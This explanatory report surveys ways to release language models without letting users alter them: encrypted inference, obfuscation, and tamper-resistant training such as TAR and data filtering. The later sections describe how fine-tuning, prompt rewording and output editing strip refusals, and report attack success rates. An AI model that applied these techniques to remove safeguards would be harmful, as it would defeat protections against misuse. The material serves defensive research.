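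Real schemes are much harder to break. Most work on language models uses one called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into a single encrypted item, or ciphertext. As Park, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, a message m becomes the pair (a, b), where

b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q).

Here s is the secret key, a is random, e is a small random error, and "mod Q" means taking the remainder after dividing by Q, a very large number. The key's owner calculates a·s + b and gets m + e. The error stays in the answer and acts like a rounding error. After each multiplication the program has to scale the result down, which makes Q smaller, and when Q gets too small the program can't multiply again.

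### What a language model needs

A language model performs far more successive multiplications than one ciphertext allows. Bootstrapping restores a ciphertext's capacity for multiplication. The key's owner supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the computer uses it to run the decryption formula under encryption. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same number without revealing the number.

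Bootstrapping is slow. With the settings in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a ciphertext allows 13 successive multiplications before it needs a bootstrap. Each bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,890 bootstraps when Llama-3-8B read a single 128-token prompt.

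CKKS also has no operation for division, square roots or exponentials, all of which occur in every layer of a language model. Designers replace them with polynomials, or with repeated steps that use only addition and multiplication. To find 1/x, for example, a program can start with a guess, y, and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − xy). For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.24999936. Each round uses up two successive multiplications, and if the first guess is poor, the program needs more rounds or never reaches the answer.

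The hardest step is softmax, which a model uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier token. It takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total, and its inputs vary widely. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) rewrites the formula to avoid the division. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the model in CKKS but moves operations that CKKS handles poorly, such as division, to a second encryption scheme that can look up answers in a table. On an ordinary processor, this cut the time for one encrypted division from about 45 seconds to 4.8 seconds.

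A polynomial is accurate only within the range its designer chose, and a wider range requires a longer polynomial. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system for running Llama-3-8B under encryption. They set its ranges by measuring the values at each layer on sample text and adding a 20% margin. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside its range, and Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to hostile inputs as a problem for future work.

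### Who holds the decryption key

| Key holder | Where the model runs | Form of the weights there | What each answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Developer's server | Ordinary | The developer's server |
| Developer | User's machine | Encrypted | Decryption by the developer |
| Several parties jointly | The parties' machines | Split or encrypted | Participation by the parties |

In nearly all the research, the user holds the key. The user encrypts a prompt and sends it to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, *EncryptedLLM*, 2025). A hospital could therefore use a hosted model without revealing its records. Such privacy is one of the main reasons customers want a local copy. But the developer has not released the model and can still withdraw the service.

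The developer also cannot detect misuse. Its server could run a filter under encryption and blank out forbidden answers, but the developer would not know when this had happened and so could not close the user's account. Kun (2026), who works on Google's compiler for homomorphic encryption, describes the same difficulty with fingerprint checks, where the server cannot act on the result because it cannot decrypt it.

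For a locked release, the developer would have to publish encrypted weights and keep the decryption key. The user could type an ordinary prompt and run the model at home, but the output would be unreadable until the developer decrypted it. If the developer went out of business or decided to stop decrypting outputs, the user could no longer use the model.

This arrangement works much like a hosted service, because the developer must approve every output. The developer can cap the number of answers, refuse a customer or stop altogether. The user pays for the computing, which costs far more than it would on the developer's own server. But the prompt stays with the user, who could also hide the answer with a random mask, like those in SLIP, and remove the mask after decryption. The developer would then approve outputs without being able to read them.

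Encrypting the weights would not stop people from changing them either. In the toy scheme, someone who knows neither the key nor the original digit can add 5 to the encrypted 2 and get 45,062, which decrypts to 7. A user could likewise add changes to encrypted weights, and in principle even fine-tune them under encryption, though that would take an enormous amount of computation. Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption does not by itself show that a computation was done correctly. Before decrypting anything, the developer would need proof that it came from the approved model and that it was an answer, not a piece of the weights.

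Researchers have also shown that CKKS can leak its key to someone who has both the ciphertexts and their decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat avoid this risk because their server never receives a decrypted result. A user running a model with encrypted weights would receive one with every answer, so the developer would need a version of CKKS with stronger protection against this leak.

A developer could put the decryption key in a TEE inside the user's machine, so that the user wouldn't have to ask the developer to decrypt outputs. But anyone who extracted the key could decrypt the weights, so the release would again be only as secure as the chip. Running the whole model in the TEE would offer similar protection and slow inference by only a few percent.

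In secure multi-party computation, several parties run the model together without any of them seeing all the data. For example, two parties might split a weight of 7 into 52 and −45 and hold one number each. If the split is random, neither number alone reveals anything about the weight. The parties can add split numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Park and colleagues say the main drawbacks are the many rounds of communication and the assumption that the parties do not collude. Parties can also split a decryption key so that it works only when enough of them contribute.

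A developer could use either method to give joint control of a model to, say, two universities. Neither university could then run or leak the model alone, and either could halt it. This might suit a model that the developer does not want to control alone, but users would depend on both universities, and the two could expose the weights by pooling what they held.

### Speed and accuracy

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 systems based on CKKS had run language models of up to eight billion weights from start to finish by 2026. It cautions that differences in hardware, software and reporting make the results hard to compare. The shortest prompt time in the table below comes from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In every system in the table, the server holds the unencrypted weights and the user holds the key.

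| Source | Model and hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight RTX PRO 6000s | Reading a 128-token prompt | 21.6 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Reading a 128-token prompt | 94.5 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight B200s | Reading a 128-token prompt | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Reading a 128-token prompt | 366 s |
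| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | Reading 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | Writing one token | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | Writing one token | 311–407 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one H100 | Writing one token | 544 s |

Park and colleagues timed a single layer and multiplied by 32, the number of layers in the model. Kanpak and Unat needed 544 seconds per token even for a tiny model from 2019, and most of that time went on 1,072 bootstraps. Reading the prompt took a further 77 minutes. The key's owner usually decrypts the model's output after every token, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat's server instead picks each token under encryption, which adds only about 2% to its running time and lets the owner go offline until the whole answer is ready.

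Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B processes a 128-token prompt in about 0.03 seconds on one H100 without encryption. The best encrypted time on the same chip is about 3,000 times longer. The gap is similar for generating text. A 700-token answer takes about 22 seconds at the speed of the ordinary Llama-3-8B in the TaylorMLP tests. With encryption, the same answer would take more than six hours at the speed Park's group estimated with eight GPUs, and two and a half days at the best speed Yu's group achieved with one.

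Multi-party systems are not clearly faster. *PUMA* (2023) claimed inference on LLaMA-7B in five minutes. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BumbleBee, a later two-party system, takes about eight minutes per token on the same model.

Accuracy is a smaller problem. It is often measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Yu et al. found that their substitutes raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by an average of 1.6% across five datasets, slightly more than the 1.4% for an earlier system, *Cachemir* (2026). The methods in *MOAI* (2026) failed the same test because the model's values exceeded the range those methods could handle. In Fan et al.'s system, the polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. Both groups tested the substitutes without encryption, so their figures leave out some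 of the error that encryption adds. You et al. checked encrypted results and found an error of 0.035% in the numbers from which the model picks its next token.

A release with encrypted weights would be slower than any system in the table. When the weights are unencrypted, most of the work is multiplying encrypted values by plain ones. With encrypted weights, nearly every multiplication would involve two encrypted values, which Park and colleagues say takes much more computation.

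Storage would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's weights took up 112 terabytes in the format CKKS requires. They reduced this to just under one terabyte by exploiting repeated patterns in the data. Encryption hides such patterns, so a developer shipping encrypted weights would need another way to save space.

### Whether chips and compilers could close the gap

Optimists can point to rapid progress. In January 2026, Park and colleagues cited a published time of 295 seconds for Llama-3-8B to read a 128-token prompt on eight H100s. Jayashankar and colleagues later cut this to 62 seconds, and in November You and colleagues reached 25.3 seconds. Three or four more years of such gains would eliminate the present gap.

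Much of the improvement came from better compilers. A compiler built by You et al. automatically decides how to divide the work among GPUs. Its plan ran in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s, close to the 20 seconds that Park et al. reported for a specialised system. But some of these gains came from removing waste and can't be repeated. For example, better memory management alone cut one time reported by Jayashankar et al. from 3,334 seconds to 275.

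Specialised chips may help less than their supporters hope. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with published chip designs and found that the fastest design was only 4.4 times faster on average. The designs' speeds came from simulations, not finished chips. The group also argues that such chips cannot handle models too big for their memory, including Llama-3-8B. One member of the group works for NVIDIA.

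New encryption schemes are another possibility. CKKS has no built-in way to multiply tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's computation. A recent scheme called GL has one, but *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports that a straightforward version would need terabytes of GPU memory even for small language models. The paper presents software designed to reduce that requirement.

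Companies report better results on smaller models. Kun says that colleagues using Google's compiler have run an encrypted recommendation model in about half a second on one GPU, roughly 50 times slower than ordinary inference. This is a vendor's claim, and Google had not yet released the work. Kun expects further gains from specialized chips, and Google plans to support hardware from Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys. But he considers encrypted language models still very far from practical, and is looking for uses that need only small models and have few users.

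Faster hardware would speed up a model released with encrypted weights, but the user would still need the developer to decrypt each answer. To run the model without the developer, the user would need a key that could decrypt the model's answers but not its weights. Cryptographers study this idea alongside program obfuscation.

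## Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it produces them. Someone who downloaded an obfuscated model could enter ordinary prompts and read the answers offline, on a computer with no special chip, without seeing the weights. The developer would not have to decrypt anything. In theory, obfuscation is the closest match to a release that people can run but not change. Jain and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers behind SLIP, call it the "theoretically obvious" way to protect a model on someone else's machine, but they developed a split design instead because existing obfuscators are extremely impractical even for simple functions.

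Programmers have scrambled code informally for decades, often to stop players from modifying games. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin compares these methods to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. He also describes cryptographers' long effort to find a method they can prove secure.

He also points out that users can copy an obfuscated program and go back to a fresh copy at any time, so the program cannot keep a reliable record of what it has done. A developer therefore couldn't build a query limit into an obfuscated model or revoke the model after release.

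### Black-box security

The most ambitious goal is virtual black-box security. An obfuscated program, Obf(P), should reveal nothing about the original program, P, that people couldn't learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker, A, who holds the obfuscated program, there must be an efficient simulator, S, who can only query P and does almost as well:

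|Pr[A(Obf(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ ε.

An output of 1 stands for any yes-or-no conclusion about P, such as "its third weight is positive". The superscript means that S can query P, and ε is negligibly small.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and co-authors proved that no method achieves this for all programs. They constructed a program that gives itself away when it runs on its own code. Let α and β be two secret random strings of 128 bits each, and give the program two modes:

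- In mode 1, it takes a string, x, and returns β if x = α. Otherwise it returns 0.
- In mode 2, it takes another program, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it returns 0.

Anyone who has the code can feed mode 1 to mode 2 and get 1. This works no matter how thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the code, because the scrambled version must still return β when given α. If a dummy that always returns 0 replaces mode 1, the same experiment gives 0, so anyone who has the code can tell the two versions apart.

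Someone who can only send queries has almost no chance of doing so. Mode 1 returns 0 for all but one of 2¹²⁸ strings. Mode 2 returns 0 unless the user submits a program that turns α into β, and the user knows neither string. The code can also leak something much worse than a single yes or no. If mode 2 returned a password instead of 1, everyone with the code could obtain it, but people with only query access could not.

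The proof rules out a universal method for black-box security, but it leaves open whether someone could achieve it for a particular model. Barak's program is contrived, and no language model takes in a file as large as its own weights and runs it. But a developer who wanted that security for a model would need a proof specific to that model or to programs like it.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

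The same 2001 paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take any two circuits, C₀ and C₁, that have the same size and give the same output for every input. (A circuit here is a program written out as simple logic gates.) An efficient attacker must be unable to tell which one the developer obfuscated:

|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

This resembles the leakage game that Yang and colleagues defined for model weights, except that here the two original programs must behave identically. Otherwise an attacker could distinguish them just by running the released program.

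Suppose one program computes 3x + 4x and another computes 9x − 2x. An obfuscator that meets the definition hides which of the two the developer wrote, but anyone can still find the number 7 by entering x = 1.

The definition does not require the result to look scrambled. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could find the smallest circuit that gives the same outputs, break any tie alphabetically, and publish that circuit. Every equivalent program would produce the same file, so nobody could tell which one the developer had started from. In the example, that file might read "multiply x by 7".

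Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum nevertheless showed that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is the best possible kind of obfuscation. Their argument compares iO with any other method that turns P into an equivalent program, P′. If P is padded to the same size as P′ and iO is applied to both, then by definition nobody can tell the two results apart. Anyone holding P′ could apply iO to it, so iO(P′) reveals nothing that P′ does not. Therefore iO(P) reveals no more than P′ does, and the other method hides P's secrets no better than iO.

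For years nobody knew whether iO was achievable. Cryptographers proposed the first general construction in 2013, but it relied on an assumption that later turned out to be false. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented a construction for all circuits and proved that anyone who broke it would also refute at least one well-studied assumption. The obfuscated program's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the original's size, though the power can be large. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the result as theory but judged it "not even remotely close to being practical" (*Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, 2020).

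### What the definition promises about a model

| Property of the released model | Does iO guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| It gives the same answers as the original | Yes |
| Users can't tell which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer started from | Yes, if the programs are the same size |
| Users can't recover the weights | Only if some equivalent program of the same size would hide them |
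| Users can't retrain it or remove its refusals | Only if some equivalent program of the same size would prevent this |
| Users can't distil it or find prompts that get past its refusals | No |

The two conditional answers depend on facts about neural networks that nobody has established, but we can say more about refusals. Suppose a model learned the recipe for a poison but refuses to reveal it in response to any prompt, and that another model of the same size could give exactly the same answers without ever having learned the recipe. By Goldwasser and Rothblum's argument, the obfuscated version of the first model reveals no more than the second would, so the recipe is hidden even from someone who takes the file apart. This holds even if the developer never finds the second model.

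This argument fails if even one prompt extracts the recipe from the first model, because a model that never learned the recipe would answer that prompt differently. Obfuscation also does little to contain general skills, because any program that writes software as well as the original must have much of the ability needed to attack a computer network, whether or not it refuses to do so.

Users could also modify a model's behaviour without access to its weights. They could write a program that rewords prompts before the model receives them, or train a small second model to edit the first model's answers.

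### Functional encryption

Functional encryption provides the kind of limited key that a release with encrypted weights would need. An ordinary decryption key reveals the whole message m, but a functional key for a function f reveals only f(m). For example, a key for addition could turn an encryption of the pair (7, 5) into 12 without revealing the two numbers.

A developer could encrypt a model's weights and issue a key for the function "run these weights on this prompt". The user would get the answer and learn nothing more about the weights. But each key would work for only one prompt, so the user would have to ask the developer for a new key each time. Obfuscation requires a way for users to add their own input.

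The usual solution builds up the input one bit at a time. The released file begins with an encryption of the program and an empty input. The first functional key turns this into two new encryptions, one with 0 as the first bit and one with 1. The user keeps the one that matches the intended input and applies the next key to it. After the last bit, a final key reveals the program's output. The process is very slow because each decryption includes computing a complete encryption.

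*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces these nested encryptions with multiplication of tables of numbers. The developer publishes two tables for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. A user whose input is 010 multiplies a starting value by the first bit's 0 table, the second bit's 1 table and the third bit's 0 table. A 64-bit input has about 18 quintillion possible values, but this step needs only 128 tables.

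### A small program that decrypts only proved results

The project proposal *MachinaIO*, by Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi, describes a design that avoids obfuscating the whole program. Homomorphic encryption would do the main computation, and a small obfuscated program would decrypt the result. The design could be applied to a model.

1. The developer publishes the encrypted weights, along with a small obfuscated program that contains the decryption key.
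2. The user runs the model on the encrypted weights and gets an encrypted answer.
3. The user's computer also produces a succinct proof, a short file showing that it carried out the computation correctly.
4. The obfuscated program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program decrypts the answer, and otherwise it returns nothing.

If the check accepts only the published weights and the approved model, a user who altered the weights could not get a readable answer. No one could get the encrypted weights themselves decrypted either, because they are not the output of an approved computation. The developer would no longer have to inspect and decrypt each output.

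The design still requires users to run the whole model under homomorphic encryption. Even if the obfuscator itself required no computation, an answer would take hours, and users would also have to generate the proofs.

Current software also cannot handle the obfuscated part. In a June 2025 update, the *MachinaIO* proposal identified the size of the proof as the main bottleneck. Suitable proofs are more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, while the team's implementation could accept only a few bits of input. Matching the security proof exactly would also require some parameters to grow on the order of 2ᴸ for an input of L bits. The team planned to ignore this requirement until it built a production version, reasoning that smaller parameters would not necessarily make the scheme vulnerable. Until then, its software would lack the security proof's full guarantee.

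In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) propose a single obfuscated program that many applications could share. Several parties could create it jointly, and it would remain secure as long as at least one was honest. For a model release, this would mean no single company had to be trusted with the decryption key. The design is meant for private transactions on Ethereum, and it still lacks practical ways to prove encrypted computations correct and to check those proofs inside the obfuscated program.

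### Speed and size

Early obfuscators produced files too large to use. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one family of methods, file size grew roughly as the 10.92th power of the original formula's size, s. Researchers then reduced this to s⁵, which is still a million billion for a formula of size 1,000.

Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for obfuscating a very simple function, which checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes and produce an 11.6-gigabyte program that takes 77 seconds to run. An ordinary processor does the same check in less than a billionth of a second.

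Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has since tried to build a more general obfuscator. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park announced "the first signs of practical iO" in *Hello, World* (May 2025). Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter based on an interview with the team. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so anyone could learn everything the program does by running it 16 times.

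These figures also make the method look better than it is, because the software was incomplete. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, acknowledged that the software encrypted only a secret key and left the rest of the circuit unencrypted. One component could not be proved secure, and the chosen parameters might have been too optimistic.

The June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* still describes iO as "far from practical". It estimates that multiplying tables makes the step from functional encryption to obfuscation at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster. But decrypting the functional encryption now takes nearly all the time, and Suegami and colleagues estimate that the improved step accounts for less than 10⁻³¹% of the total. Even if that step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

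Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, is more hopeful. He writes that Diamond iO has reduced the running time from "galactic" to "planetary" and may need only a few more optimisations to become usable for some purposes. This seems optimistic given the paper's own estimates, at least for a version with realistic security.

The team's next target was an input of at least 64 bits. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled this for the third quarter of 2026 and called it the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". The team planned to present the result at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference. Devcon has since taken place, but the team does not appear to have published a 64-bit result.

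*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, August 2026) shows how to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length, starting from a weaker form of iO than earlier methods required. This would suit prompts better than obfuscating circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length. But it covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a certain kind of mathematical proof, and it does not address the running time.

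### Comparison with a language model

A model with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications and a similar number of additions to produce one token. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has roughly 300 logic gates, so the multiplications alone require about two trillion gates, compared with 31 for the 32-bit check.

Even on the very generous assumption that size and running time grow only in proportion to the number of gates, at the rate estimated for the 32-bit check, the obfuscated model would take up nearly 800 billion gigabytes and need about 165,000 years to produce one token. With growth of s⁵, both figures would be far higher.

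A language model's input is also much longer than the 4-bit input in the benchmark. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes 15 bits, so a 128-token prompt takes 1,920 bits, or 480 times as many. The design that combines obfuscation with homomorphic encryption avoids putting trillions of gates inside the obfuscator, but its proofs are 80,000 bits long, far longer than the prompt.

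### How much overhead is unavoidable

Better methods could greatly reduce this overhead, but not eliminate it. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient obfuscator must sometimes add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. Their proof relies on a standard assumption, roughly that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If that assumption were false, an obfuscator could efficiently find the smallest equivalent circuit and would need no extra gates.

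This minimum is small, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient way to obfuscate models. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a circuit of two trillion gates would have to grow by only about 2.4%. One existing construction roughly doubles a program's length and adds an amount that depends on the length of the input, though the added amount can be huge in practice.

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large table of weights. Lu and colleagues also proved, under the same assumption, that no general method can obfuscate the program and leave the table as an ordinary file if the obfuscated program's size must depend only on the original program's size and not on the table's. A general-purpose obfuscator would therefore have to transform the weights too, as the design with homomorphic encryption does by encrypting them.

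### Obfuscation without a proof

Some researchers hope to make obfuscation faster by no longer basing its security on well-studied mathematical problems. Diamond iO's security already depends partly on new assumptions about noisy equations. Cryptographers have found attacks on some versions of one of these assumptions, and the team has changed its scheme to avoid the attacks it knows of.

*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, a method that adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same job. Its designers have no proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem. They point out that ordinary encryption and hash functions have no such proof either, and that people trust them because decades of attacks have failed. Hash functions took roughly thirty years to mature, and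 the designers hope to use AI to shorten that process to a few years.

Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet" and notes that many earlier attempts to hide secrets inside software have failed. The risk is easier to accept for a payment system, whose operators can replace a broken scheme, than for a model whose copies nobody can recall.

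## Open weights trained to resist harmful fine-tuning

Obfuscation, encryption and trusted hardware all depend on keeping a model's weights secret. A developer can instead train the model to resist harmful fine-tuning, then publish the weights in plain form. Anyone could run the model offline with ordinary software, inspect its internal activity and fine-tune it on legal documents or Welsh text. But if the method worked, someone who fine-tuned it to help make a biological weapon would get a model that was still bad at the task.

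This training aims to make some changes to the model harder, not to prevent all modification. Researchers usually measure the difficulty in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusals in a handful of steps, because the weights still contain the ability to do what the model was refusing to do. A developer who wants a stronger safeguard can train the finished model against simulated attacks, or keep dangerous material out of its training data.

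### Training against simulated attacks

Peter Henderson and co-authors proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023. They simulated someone trying to teach an older kind of language model a harmful task, and rewarded the model for making large errors on that task.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to modern chatbots. They found that rewarding large errors was not enough, because the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack but stayed low in later ones. Their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

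1. The developer takes an ordinary model and suppresses its knowledge of a dangerous subject with an existing technique. Fine-tuning can easily reverse this on its own.
2. The training program simulates an attacker, fine-tuning the model on the dangerous subject for up to 64 steps.
3. It measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would work less well.
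4. The same adjustment penalises any loss of ordinary ability.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times with different simulated attacks.

Formally, training looks for the weights, θ, that minimise

λ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject, and L_retain is low if the model is still good at everything else before any attack. The number λ sets how much resistance matters compared with ordinary ability. For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is lowest when the attacked model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next words, not when it guesses wrong. This choice kept the attacker from making progress at any point in the simulated attack.

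To illustrate the effect of λ with invented numbers, suppose version A of a model scores 0.65 on the harmful measure after an attack and has lost 0.02 of its ordinary ability, while version B scores 0.35 but has lost 0.13. With λ = 4, the totals are 2.62 for A and 1.53 for B, so training favours B. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.215 and 0.235, so training favours A. Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they raised λ from 1 to 4. The attacked model's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but the model's accuracy on other subjects before any attack also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

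### TAR's results and costs

The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, with most attacks running for 500 steps. It tested the model on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge but is not dangerous itself. Random guessing would score about 25%.

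| Accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best alternative, average after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| Other subjects, ordinary model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

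After the attacks, the model trained with TAR still scored close to chance in chemistry and computer security, and not far above it in biology. Models trained with the alternative methods regained most of the suppressed knowledge. But TAR also lowered scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points on the other subjects, which the developer did not want to restrict. That is a large loss for a company trying to sell or promote a model. The training also needed eight data-centre GPUs for a fairly small model, and the team says that larger models would pose computational challenges.

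TAR was less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 6.3 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity version on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose by only two points. But they acknowledge that when TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model also becomes worse at everything else. They warn that ordinary users would therefore have to keep the restricted subject out of their own data. A drug company whose internal documents touched on that subject could end up with a poor model without knowing why.

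TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the developer thinks of. Adding one more kind of simulated attack to the training cut the average biosecurity score after attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Resistance was consistent for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it varied between runs. The team found some of these limits only after outside researchers tested its first version. It then corrected its data and software and published the figures above.

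### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Suppressing knowledge a model already has tends to leave much of it in the weights, where fine-tuning can revive it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some on the full collection and some on a version without documents related to biological threats.

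They used a language model to draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter differed only in the final stage, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless and removed 4.96% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

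The team also had to fix the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on it, so a model could score that high without knowing any biology. On a version that hid the answer options from the model, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over roughly 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the earlier defences.

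Users can get around the missing knowledge by supplying it themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. They note that someone who can find the right document needs the model less. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, so a model that lacks the knowledge may also be worse at finding it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

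Filtering training data can keep facts out of a model, but so far it has not worked for behaviour. When other groups removed toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting models were not reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost anything. Results are mixed even for scientific knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole field works better than filtering out a niche topic, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

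O'Brien's group tried going further by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

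*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real flaws in software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

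The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it, so by this measure Moonshot avoided giving attackers a better open model than they already had. But the released model still solved far more tasks than K3. The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because a model that gets much better at programming also gets better at attacking programs.

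It is unclear how far O'Brien's results apply here, because O'Brien's group trained its models from scratch, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. K3 already had some hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3's safeguards did nothing to stop British and American government testers from using it to develop attacks. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking may therefore still be in K3.1 Pro's weights. The scores in the table are from before anyone fine-tuned the models for hacking, so they measure a reduction in ability, not tamper resistance. They don't show how quickly fine-tuning might restore the lost 9.5 points.

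### How well the defences hold up

Developers of these defences have usually chosen their own attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened against tampering, one of them with TAR.

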